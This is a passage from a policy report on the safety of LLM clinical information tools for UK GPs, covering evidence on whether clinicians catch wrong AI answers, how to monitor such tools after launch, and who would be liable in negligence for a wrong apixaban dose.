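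Doctors catch more wrong answers when they have something independent to check them against. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists spotted most of an LLM's hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses, though they often called them mild. In one response, the model described a finding that was not in the heart scan report, which a cardiologist could see by checking the report. The 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

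*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another reassuring result from real care. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of specialists who received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient from the notes of specialists who did not. These specialists, too, could check the chatbot's output against a source of their own, the patient. A GP looking up an unfamiliar dose has no such source until they open the guidance.

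### Do citations help?

Suppliers often point to citations as the safeguard against this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what happens when doctors read them. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each received 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw a RAG tool's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

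The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the tool. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The citations had opposite effects depending on whether the tool was right. When the tool was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the tool's answer in the cited passages, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one passage supported it.

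A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For example, a genuine passage giving 5 mg as the normal dose of apixaban would appear to confirm the apixaban error. The sample is small, so although 8 out of 23 is 35%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers observed which passages the doctors found convincing but did not assign good and bad passages at random, so the result does not prove that the citations caused the doctors to accept wrong answers.

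Conditions in the study were also better for checking than those in a GP's surgery. The software highlighted the relevant sentences and would not let doctors continue until they had judged every passage. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the tool's, so they had a position to defend, unlike a GP who has no answer of their own.

There seem to be no good figures on how often clinicians open citations in ordinary use. Some of the American and Dutch doctors checked references and said this gave them a sense of security, but a reference may reassure people who never read it. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations increased trust in an LLM's answers even when the experimenters picked them at random.

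Registration can also reassure users. *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025), an evaluation of iatroX that included a survey of 1,223 users, found that the tool's registration with the MHRA fostered trust. But the tool is registered in Class I, which requires no outside check, so some clinicians may be less careful because they assume one took place. A supplier can easily record how often users open its links, and buyers should ask for that figure.

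### Evidence from clinics in Nairobi

The largest studies of clinicians using an LLM tool with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, has had two versions, and the difference between them matters for a tool that answers only when asked.

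In the first version, the clinician pressed a button and GPT-4o commented on the notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from the summer of 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those 115 (58%), the clinician's final notes reflected the harmful advice fully or in part, though follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

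Clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of consultations, so they were not simply following its recommendations. The tool reduced the risk in only about a fifth of the cases where the clinician's own notes raised a safety concern. A current model would probably give harmful advice less often, but clinicians would be no better at rejecting the harmful advice that remained.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. It now reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16%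 fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The software alone did not produce this benefit. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then appointed enthusiastic staff to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told them how they compared with their peers. After that, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell substantially.

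A randomised trial of almost the same tool followed, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms and unplanned referrals to more advanced care. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

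A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered 72% of their responses unjustified. Only 42 of the alerts were unsafe to any degree, so most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on good advice.

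Wu and colleagues found something similar in a randomised study with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. They gave 101 American generalist doctors written cases, some with access to the model. The doctors wrote better plans with AI than without it, but they left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had included every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own. Frequent disagreement with a tool is therefore poor evidence that clinicians are filtering out its mistakes.

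The benefits in Nairobi do not carry over easily to a clinical information tool. The second version of AI Consult checks a decision that a clinician has already made, whereas a GP who asks about apixaban gets the tool's answer first and has to check it. The benefits of that version therefore don't show that clinicians would catch the software's mistakes. AI Consult can also raise something the clinician has overlooked, but a tool that waits for a question can't warn a GP who never thought to ask about the woman's kidneys. The first version is the closer match, although it read the whole note rather than answering a typed question. British GPs train for much longer than clinical officers, so they may well reject more bad advice, but these studies did not test that.

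### Can design and training help?

The dermatology study gives some support for showing the source text beside the answer. Doctors usually kept their own correct answer if they could see that the text did not support the tool's answer. Quoting only part of the source is dangerous, so for apixaban the tool should quote every rule for lowering the dose, including the one on creatinine clearance, next to the patient's own figures. Chanda and colleagues also suggest testing tools that indicate whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

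Showing the guideline's date is very easy, but there is little direct evidence on whether it helps. A GP who sees "2014" still has to know that NICE has since replaced the guideline. A label reading "replaced in 2021" would be clearer, and removing the old text from the index would be safer than either.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's reasoning helps clinicians spot its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases and varied how GPT-4, now an old model, presented its diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI help, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning helped them correct the model's errors. Yet when the model was wrong, these radiologists repeated its diagnosis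 30% of the time, similar to the 25% to 31% among those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Radiologists did worse when they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same answer in 63% to 80% of cases. The alternatives don't seem to have made them more careful, even though they signalled doubt. An LLM's stated confidence is not a reliable sign of whether its answer is right. A warning that names a specific gap, such as "no weight given", is more useful, and ordinary software can detect such gaps.

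Refusing to answer when the guidance doesn't cover a question protects patients without relying on anyone to spot a wrong answer. But cautious tools may refuse many questions. In the benchmark tests behind the dermatology study, the software rated the evidence it found as sufficient for only 45% of 4,855 questions, even after up to three rounds of searching. Refusal therefore works best with a library that covers most of what clinicians ask, which is another reason to include the BNF if its publishers ever allow it.

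The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. A more promising approach is to have clinicians practise on answers that contain known errors and then show them which errors they missed, though the evidence for this is still at an early stage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked with a chatbot.

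*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment. Practising doctors treated the patients and saw the results, but struggled to learn from them that the system was wrong. Experience alone may therefore not teach a GP to distrust a faulty tool, so trainers should state plainly which of its answers were wrong.

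Penda's personal feedback changed clinicians' behaviour, but it rewarded them for resolving alerts. A health service that copied it would need to give equal credit for rejecting wrong answers, or it could train its staff to defer to the AI.

### The safety investigators' inquiry

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, is examining how these problems arise with ambient scribes. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported the start of the inquiry on 6 August. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* states that hospitals' adoption of scribes is outpacing understanding of the risks, and that national work has focused more on efficiency than on safety.

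The inquiry covers acute hospital care for adults. It will look at how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and at how people locally and nationally understand who is accountable. Clinical information tools are outside its scope, but parts of the analysis should apply to them because HSSIB will use a framework it has developed for AI systems in general. The report is due in summer 2027.

In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth welcomed the proposal that the MHRA guide manufacturers on building human factors into the development, design and testing of AI devices. Human factors is the study of how people, equipment and working conditions affect one another. Applying it to a clinical information tool would mean testing whether the tool gives the right dose and whether a hurried GP would notice if it didn't.

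### How much credit can a safety case give?

A hazard log can list the GP's check as a control, but the trust still has to decide how much that check lowers the risk. The following figures are from the studies that come closest to measuring this.

| Study | Wrong advice | Share that clinicians did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, first version of AI Consult | Harmful recommendation, given on request | 42% |
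| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong answer, when the doctor had already chosen the right one | 65% overall, 35% if a citation seemed to support the tool |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis on screen in a difficult case | 44% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 | 20% to 75%, depending on the format |

The tasks differ too much for a meaningful average, and none involves a British GP asking a dosing question. Still, these figures don't support assuming that clinicians stop nine in ten wrong answers. Half is a closer estimate, and the share is lower when a citation looks convincing.

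Comparisons between doctors and tools also suggest that doctors are not good at catching wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which doctors working with an LLM did not reliably outperform the LLM alone. In the dermatology study, the doctors were no more accurate than the tool they were checking. They would have been more accurate if they had been good at rejecting its mistakes while accepting its correct answers.

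In a safety case, it would therefore be reasonable to assume that human checking halves the number of dangerous answers clinicians act on, provided the source text is beside the answer and the users know the subject. The safety case should include no such reduction for omissions, because an answer that leaves out the rule on creatinine clearance contains nothing that looks wrong. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the tests of LLMs' answers, so this exclusion covers much of the risk.

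Halving the number of wrong answers that clinicians act on is useful, but it doesn't make the hazard negligible. In the earlier national example, clinicians would still act on about 25 of the 50 dangerous apixaban answers a year. That reduction would not justify lowering the likelihood in the hazard log from "low" to "very low".

A rule that prescribers must confirm every dose in the BNF should count for more as a safeguard than an instruction to review the output, because it doesn't depend on the GP suspecting an error. The trust would need evidence that busy staff follow the rule, and that they check the section on kidney function as well as the normal dose.

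A supplier that wants to claim that clinicians catch more than half of wrong answers should measure how many they catch. It could ask 100 clinicians to use the tool with simulated patients under ordinary time pressure and, without warning them, plant one dangerous answer among the sound ones each clinician sees. If 90 of the 100 caught it, the true rate for errors of that kind would very probably be above 80%. The planted errors should include omissions and answers with convincing citations, because clinicians seem most likely to miss those.

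## Can monitoring find harm in time?

If clinicians stop only about half of a tool's wrong answers, the health service has to find the rest through monitoring, which means checking the answers, and what happens to patients, while staff use the tool. Monitoring has to be fast as well as accurate. A check that takes ten weeks to detect a fault might be good enough for one practice, but a national tool that answers 90,000 questions a working day would give 4.5 million answers in that time.

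### What changes after launch

A tool can pass every test before launch and go wrong later, even if nobody at the trust has changed it. No single check detects all the likely causes.

| Change | Example of what could go wrong | Check most likely to detect it | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the LLM | The new model treats eGFR as creatinine clearance | Rerunning a fixed set of test questions before release | The supplier, or an outside tester with access |
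| NICE updates its guidance | The old passage stays in the index | Comparing the index with NICE's current list, and asking questions whose answers have changed | The supplier; anyone can ask the questions |
| Retrieval settings shift | The passage on kidney function drops out of the top ten | Measuring how often the search finds the right passage | Usually only the supplier |
| Staff ask new kinds of question | A kidney ward starts using a tool tested in GP practices | Comparing topics in the logs each month, then reviewing answers on the new ones | The supplier or trust, whichever holds the logs |

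The supplier may not know about every change either. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), models rented from another company can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. Running a few dozen test questions every night would give some warning of unannounced changes.

Small changes also add up. If a supplier accepts any update that raises the error rate by no more than a tenth, ten updates could multiply the rate by 2.6. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that experts at the February 2026 event agreed that change plans should deal with this explicitly, but did not settle when accumulated small changes should trigger a new assessment. A simple precaution is to compare each version with both the one it replaces and the one that passed the original tests.

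### A monitoring system, step by step

Monitoring starts with logs. For each answer, the supplier records the question, the passages retrieved and their dates, the model version, the settings, the time and the site.

Logs also contain patient data. The supplier can remove names and replace each user's identity with a code, but a reviewer needs the woman's age, weight and creatinine to judge whether 2.5 mg was right. It makes more sense to keep those details, limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period. The trust should hold the key to the codes so that it can trace a patient if a reviewer finds a dangerous answer. NHS England had a related problem with Safe Summarisation, its tool for drafting summaries of hospital stays. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) reports that identifiable information about staff, and possibly patients, could pass through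 the feedback system. The project ended before the team resolved this.

The supplier also reruns the test questions after every change. It should compare the old and new versions answer by answer, because two models can make the same number of errors on different questions. Ordinary software can check details such as whether a dose is still 2.5 mg, so clinicians need to mark only the answers that have changed in substance. Someone also has to update the expected answers when NICE changes a recommendation, and add new questions so that the set continues to resemble what clinicians ask.

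Clinicians review a sample of real answers. Users can report other answers, ideally with a button that attaches the log entry so that a GP doesn't have to describe the problem. Somebody should reply to each report, since staff who hear nothing back are unlikely to send another.

The trust and supplier should agree before launch what will make them withdraw a topic or the whole tool. A confirmed answer that could kill a patient on an anticoagulant is a good reason to switch off anticoagulant questions the same day, but not questions about eczema. For the whole tool, the trigger could be a rise in the overall rate of serious errors. NHS England's team based the choice between suspending a tool at one site and suspending it everywhere on whether the remedy affected the whole system or only some users, not on how many hospitals had noticed the problem. An outdated guideline in the central index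 would therefore mean a national suspension even if only one GP had reported it.

The right error threshold depends on what the tool replaces. When experts advising the MHRA discussed automated transcription, some wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they could not guarantee that accuracy themselves. For a clinical information tool, the fair comparison is a GP looking up a dose under the same time pressure, and a trust could measure how often GPs make errors doing this before launch.

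The last step is a fallback. Going back to the previous version is quick but possible only while the model's developer still runs the old model. Otherwise clinicians have to return to the guideline. Participants at the MHRA workshop said that healthcare services often struggle to go back to working without an AI system, because staffing and routines have adapted to it. This should be easier for a clinical information tool, since NICE's website and the BNF remain available. But a trust should still rehearse by switching the tool off for an afternoon and checking whether staff can find the right dose. Participants were also unsure whether the supplier or the trust is responsible for keeping a service going when the software fails, so the contract should specify who is responsible.

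### What 200 answers a week can show

Suppose 0.5% of a tool's answers contain a serious error, and clinicians review 200 random answers a week. At five minutes each, this takes about 17 hours. The chance that they see at least one serious error is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the error rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of finding at least one error in a weekly sample of 200 answers rises from about 63% to about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Reviewers are likely to find an error in any given week at either rate, and a week without one does not show that the system is safe. They would find an average of one error a week at the lower rate and two at the higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

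They could instead raise an alarm only when they find an unusually large number. The table shows how well this works with larger samples.

| Answers reviewed | Reviewers' time | Serious errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 0.5% | Chance of an alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 hours | 3 or more | 8% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 83 hours | 9 or more | 7% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 167 hours | 16 or more | 5% | 84% |
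| 4,000 | 333 hours | 28 or more | 5% | 98% |

A team that reviews 200 answers a week would need ten weeks to review 2,000. If the rate of serious errors in a national tool rose from 0.5% to 1%, the tool would make 450 extra serious errors a day, or 22,500 over those ten weeks.

Tools that make fewer serious errors are harder to monitor this way. The validation plan for testing before launch sets a limit of 0.1%, a fifth of the 0.5% rate used in the table. At 0.1%, reviewers who check 200 answers a week would see no serious error in about four weeks out of five. They would need 10,000 answers to detect a doubling of the error rate as reliably as 2,000 answers do at 0.5%.

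Targeted samples are much more efficient when reviewers know where to look. Suppose a new model starts to use eGFR instead of creatinine clearance, and one in ten of its answers about anticoagulants gives a dangerous dose. The national tool answers about 450 such questions a day, so the 45 dangerous answers raise its overall error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. A random sample of 200 answers has less than a 10% chance of including at least one of these errors, while a sample of 50 anticoagulant answers has a 99.5% chance.

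| Check | Likely time to find the fault | Dangerous answers by then |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions rerun before release | Before any clinician uses the new model | None |
| 50 anticoagulant answers reviewed each day | 1 day | About 45 |
| 200 random answers reviewed each week | 10 to 11 weeks | About 2,400 |

The first row applies only if the test set includes patients near the dosing threshold and the supplier reruns it. The second applies only if someone thought to watch anticoagulants. Random sampling is slow, but it can find faults in topics that nobody considered risky, so reviewers should reserve some time for it. They should also check answers given just after an update, and cases where a clinician immediately rephrased the question, because rephrasing often means the first answer was unsatisfactory.

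### Why incident reports miss most of it

Anyone, including a patient, can report a suspected side effect of a medicine or a problem with a medical device, including software, through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. NHS staff in England also record safety events, including near misses, in Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), a national NHS service. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own centres for reports about devices. If the tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died.

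All these routes depend on somebody connecting the harm to the tool. Suppose the 78-year-old woman takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day and arrives at hospital seven weeks later with a bleed in her gut. Anticoagulants such as apixaban are well known to cause bleeding, so the hospital doctors may treat her without noticing that the dose was wrong. If they notice, they will probably record a prescribing error or send a Yellow Card about apixaban. Her record shows what the GP prescribed, but not that the GP had consulted a tool. The GP still believes the tool's answer was right and so has no reason to report it.

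The number of bleeds would not attract attention either. In the earlier national example, clinicians act on about 25 dangerous apixaban answers a year. If, for illustration, 5% of such patients would have a serious bleed within a year on the correct dose and 10% on double the dose, the 25 patients would have two or three bleeds instead of one or two. These would be scattered across 250 trusts, so no hospital could see a pattern.

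The MHRA has no remit over products that are not medical devices, so it could receive a Yellow Card about an unregulated summariser and have no power to act on it. An LFPSE record would still be useful, but only if the person who wrote it mentioned the tool.

The MHRA describes a weakness in the rules, which assume that a change in performance is a distinct event that someone can detect. Regulators usually act after an identifiable incident, but an LLM can get worse gradually without causing one. The MHRA's report suggests strengthening incident reporting for AI devices, and the National Commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme. According to HTN, the Commission also wanted more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report a decline in performance. This last proposal would help more than a better reporting form, because a manufacturer could report the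 decline before anyone had linked it to patient harm.

A health service could also search the logs for dangerous answers instead of tracing injuries back to an answer. When a reviewer finds one, the trust can use its key to contact the GP, check what the patient is taking and correct the dose. This finds patients before they bleed, and it doesn't rely on anyone suspecting the software.

### What the AI Airlock has found

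The AI Airlock has produced some of the most useful evidence on monitoring LLMs in British healthcare. Its pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four products. Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports that the pilot showed a need to monitor products on the market for changes in performance and over-reliance by users. The second phase, which ended in 2026, selected seven products from 51 applications. None was a clinical information tool, but two of the LLM products are similar enough to offer lessons.

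The manufacturer of TORTUS, an AI scribe, tested two safeguards and published results from real consultations. One safeguard removes invented content from the draft note, and the other blocks instructions meant to push the model outside its purpose. Both worked in a virtual test. In real use the first still worked, but the second had no significant effect because clinicians hardly ever tried to manipulate the system. A supplier of a clinical information tool could also make the mistake of preparing for rare misuse, by testing the tool against hostile questions and neglecting the abbreviated, incomplete ones that GPs type.

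About 39% of TORTUS's real notes showed some sign of content outside the product's intended purpose when safeguards were not active, compared with 20% when they were. Much of this content may have been harmless, so these are not rates of dangerous error. When the company counted passages of text instead of whole notes, the figures were 2.9% and 1.3%. Both sets are consistent if a typical note has about 17 passages, since 1 − 0.971¹⁷ is about 39%. A supplier can therefore report a rate about 13 times lower for the same product by counting smaller units, and buyers should ask for the share of whole answers that contain an error.

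Safe Summarisation tested change control more directly. NHS England's team deliberately changed the tool to see whether their automatic measures would detect the changes. They used invented patient notes, so this was a simulation. When they replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries became more complete and more concise but harder to read. The measures detected the change, but people had to read the summaries to understand it. Adding a few sentences that told the model to act as a senior consultant also made the summaries measurably more complete. A small edit to a tool's instructions can therefore change its answers enough to require a retest.

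The team then introduced an unfamiliar disease halfway through four weeks of notes, and the measures did not detect it. The LLM could infer roughly what the disease was from the rest of the note, and the disease was also unfamiliar to the second LLM, which marked the summaries. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context from the notes. The team concluded that checking for unexpected inputs and getting fast feedback from users would work better. Similarly, an LLM that has learned NICE's 2014 advice on atrial fibrillation may give full marks to an answer that repeats it, unless someone gives it the current guideline to mark against.

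The measure of completeness was also unreliable. Its scores varied widely when the team processed the same notes 500 times. This is a serious limitation because most severe errors are omissions. As an alternative, the team had clinicians write 49 questions that a good summary should answer. An LLM answers each question from the notes and again from the summary, and software compares the two answers. If the notes contain an answer but the summary doesn't, the summary scores zero for that question. A clinical information tool could use the same method, with questions such as "Does the answer give the rule on creatinine clearance?"

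NHS England did not complete a planned test of over-reliance. A related project measured how much clinicians edited each summary before accepting it, and this measure detected a change to the model that made the summaries worse. Less editing is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Clinicians don't edit a clinical information tool's answers, so the nearest equivalent is how often they open its sources. A steady fall in that figure would be a reason to plant test errors and see which clinicians notice them.

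The Airlock's participants disagreed about how much a supplier should be able to change without a new assessment. NHS England's change plan allowed it to replace the LLM, subject to tests and a clinical review. The workshop participants accepted small edits to the instructions, but thought that replacing the LLM should usually fall outside a plan agreed in advance. The question may not arise for many clinical information tools, because draft regulations published during the second phase allow such plans only for devices that an approved body oversees. A supplier that has declared its tool Class I has no such body.

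The third phase opened on 6 October 2026 with three years of government funding. Its first wave will cover monitoring after launch and oversight throughout a device's life, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page. Manufacturers, academics and developers of monitoring methods can apply, and the MHRA has not yet named any participants. It plans longer tests than before, which would help with the questions that the second phase left open. A six-month project cannot show, for example, whether clinicians check less carefully after two years.

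### Local or national monitoring?

Ministers currently leave monitoring to local NHS organisations. This has some advantages. Local staff know when a ward has started using the tool for a new purpose, or when its link to the patient record is supplying out-of-date body weights. They can phone the GP who received a dangerous answer.

Local organisations see too few answers to detect rare errors. A practice with four doctors who each ask three questions every working day produces 60 answers a week, and only about one every three weeks concerns an anticoagulant. The practice would need about three years to collect 50 of these, which a national team could review in an afternoon. Larger trusts would collect them faster, but each would still see only a fraction of the errors.

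Separate local reviews also waste effort. If 250 trusts each reviewed 200 answers a week, together they would need the equivalent of 111 full-time staff, and no trust could tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% within the week. If the same 50,000 answers were pooled, they could reveal a rise in the error rate from 0.02% to 0.04% in one week, with the same reliability as the 2,000-answer sample in the table. A national team that reviewed only 2,000 answers a week would need four or five people.

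The pooled figure could still hide a fault at one site, so a national service should break its results down by trust and type of user. It should also hold the test questions and rerun them itself after each update, instead of leaving suppliers to test their own updates. Trusts would then concentrate on local problems, following up patients and practising the fallback procedure.

NHS England runs the Safe Summarisation tool on its Federated Data Platform, which brings together data from different NHS systems. It wanted every trust to use the same checks instead of inventing its own. However, the Airlock tests took place in one simulated trust, so they could not show whether this arrangement works across hospitals with different records and working practices.

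A national service would need the logs of every supplier whose tool the NHS uses, in a common format. NHS England could make that a condition of a national contract. But no one would sample wrong answers from private chatbots and free tools outside such a contract.

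## Who is liable for a wrong answer?

Suppose the tool uses the 78-year-old woman's eGFR and recommends 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, double her correct dose, and nobody catches the error. Her GP prescribes that dose, and seven weeks later she has a serious bleed in her gut. She survives an operation but needs help at home afterwards, and she wants compensation.

No court in England and Wales appears to have decided a case about generative AI that answers clinicians' questions. The best guide to what a court would do is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is a panel backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It released the final text on 7 July 2026, after a consultation, to give some early certainty in an area with few court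 cases (4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026)). The statement does not bind judges, though they have relied on the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

The taskforce concludes that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. Software is not a legal person, so the woman has to sue a person or organisation instead of the tool. An NHS patient has no contract with her GP or with the supplier, so her main claim would be in negligence.

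### The GP

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the GP owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard the law requires, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A GP owes every patient a duty of care, whether or not the GP uses AI, so the argument would be about the standard.

English courts use two tests to decide whether a doctor was negligent. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors in the same field would accept the decision as proper, even if others disagree. Under *Bolitho* (1997), a judge can reject that body's opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that both tests remain central when a doctor uses AI, and that expert witnesses will have to tell the court what a reasonable professional would have done when doing the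 same task in the same situation.

The GP's lawyers would look for other GPs who take doses from an approved tool without checking them. If that becomes common, they may find enough to satisfy *Bolam*. Even then, a judge could well find it illogical under *Bolitho* not to check the dose, because the MHRA had warned prescribers about this exact mistake, the BNF was easy to consult, and an overdose can kill. The GP would therefore probably lose.

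The GP might not be negligent if the mistake were harder to spot. Suppose the tool had asked for the patient's weight and creatinine and quoted the right rule, but displayed a clearance of 38 instead of 28. Under that rule, 5 mg would be the correct dose for a clearance of 38. The GP would have had to redo the calculation by hand to find the error, and few experts would call a GP negligent for not doing that.

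The woman can use her notes and the product information to show that the dose was wrong, without knowing that her GP used a tool. The tool comes into the case only if the GP offers it as an explanation, and the court will then ask how the GP used it. Clyde & Co warn that a professional who does not understand a tool well enough may struggle to show reasonable care. This should worry GPs, because few have had any training in generative AI.

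Ignoring a correct answer can be negligent too. If the tool had given the dose as 2.5 mg and the GP had prescribed 5 mg, the prescription would be just as wrong, and the log would be evidence that the GP had seen the correct dose. A GP who overrode the tool because of information it didn't have, such as a recent change in the patient's weight, would be in a much stronger position.

The taskforce also accepts that a professional could be negligent for not using AI. One of its examples, described in Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is a radiologist who does not use a highly effective system for finding tumours that was available at reasonable cost. Berz sets a stricter condition in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, arguing that however well AI performs on average, doctors have a duty to adopt or rely on it only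 when their institution has endorsed it and they can understand it well enough to make an informed judgement. On either view, a GP who reads the right dose in the BNF is unlikely to be found negligent for not using the AI tool.

The General Medical Council can act against a doctor even if nobody sues. Its prescribing guidance makes doctors responsible for the prescriptions they sign, regardless of where they got the dose. But the Council looks mainly for a continuing risk to patients or to confidence in the profession, so one honest mistake would rarely end a career.

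Defence organisations, which advise doctors and indemnify some of their work, focus on checking AI output and keeping records. Medical Protection tells doctors to check that AI-written notes reflect the consultation accurately and omit nothing relevant. The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who use a chatbot record why they used it, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is sensible for difficult cases, but a GP with ten minutes per patient can't write all that for every look-up. A tool that saved the question, answer and sources to the patient's record would record most of this automatically.

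### Did the wrong dose cause the bleed?

Apixaban can cause a bleed at the correct dose, so the defence will argue that the patient might have bled anyway. The court decides on the balance of probabilities, so she has to show that the extra dose was more than 50% likely to have caused the bleed.

The monitoring example assumed, for illustration, that 5% of such patients would have a serious bleed within a year on the correct dose and 10% on double the dose. Half of those who bled on the double dose would therefore have bled anyway, and the chance that the overdose caused her bleed is

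(10 − 5) ÷ 10 = 50%.

That falls just short, and she would lose on these statistics alone. If the double dose raised the risk to 12%, the chance would be 7 ÷ 12, or 58%, and she could recover full damages. Her lawyers would therefore look for evidence specific to her, such as a high level of apixaban in a blood sample from the day she was admitted.

Courts sometimes relax this requirement. When several careless parties contribute to one injury, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it, a material contribution from each can be enough. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that this approach already applies in some clinical negligence cases and that the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI. It could help her claim if, for example, a pharmacist had also missed an interaction and experts could not separate the effects of the two mistakes. Under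 a looser rule, from the asbestos case *Fairchild*, the claimant need only show that the defendant materially increased the risk. That rule would save her claim, but courts have confined it to a narrow group of cases.

If the patient sues the supplier, she also has to prove what the tool did, which is difficult because its answers vary and the supplier may have replaced the LLM by the time of the trial. The taskforce suggests experts could fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment, for example by running the same question many times. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds that a court can judge the patient's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant should have kept a record and didn't. A supplier that deletes its logs early to protect privacy could therefore weaken its defence.

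### The practice or the trust

Patients usually claim against an organisation rather than an individual doctor. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work, so it has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. This covers a hospital doctor or salaried GP who carelessly follows the tool, but not the tool's own errors, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another legal person.

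A trust could also be negligent itself, even if the GP was not, if it never read the supplier's safety case, ignored reports about eGFR or gave its staff no training. The hazard log would become evidence. If it showed that the trust had identified the eGFR error and relied on clinicians to notice it, the patient's lawyers would ask why the trust thought they would.

A hospital could also be liable through its "non-delegable" duty to patients, a route the taskforce added after its consultation. Under this duty, the hospital can hand work to a contractor but remains responsible if the contractor fails to take care. The taskforce's example is a trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. A GP practice may well owe the same duty. In *Hughes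 v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed it to NHS patients treated by self-employed dentists.

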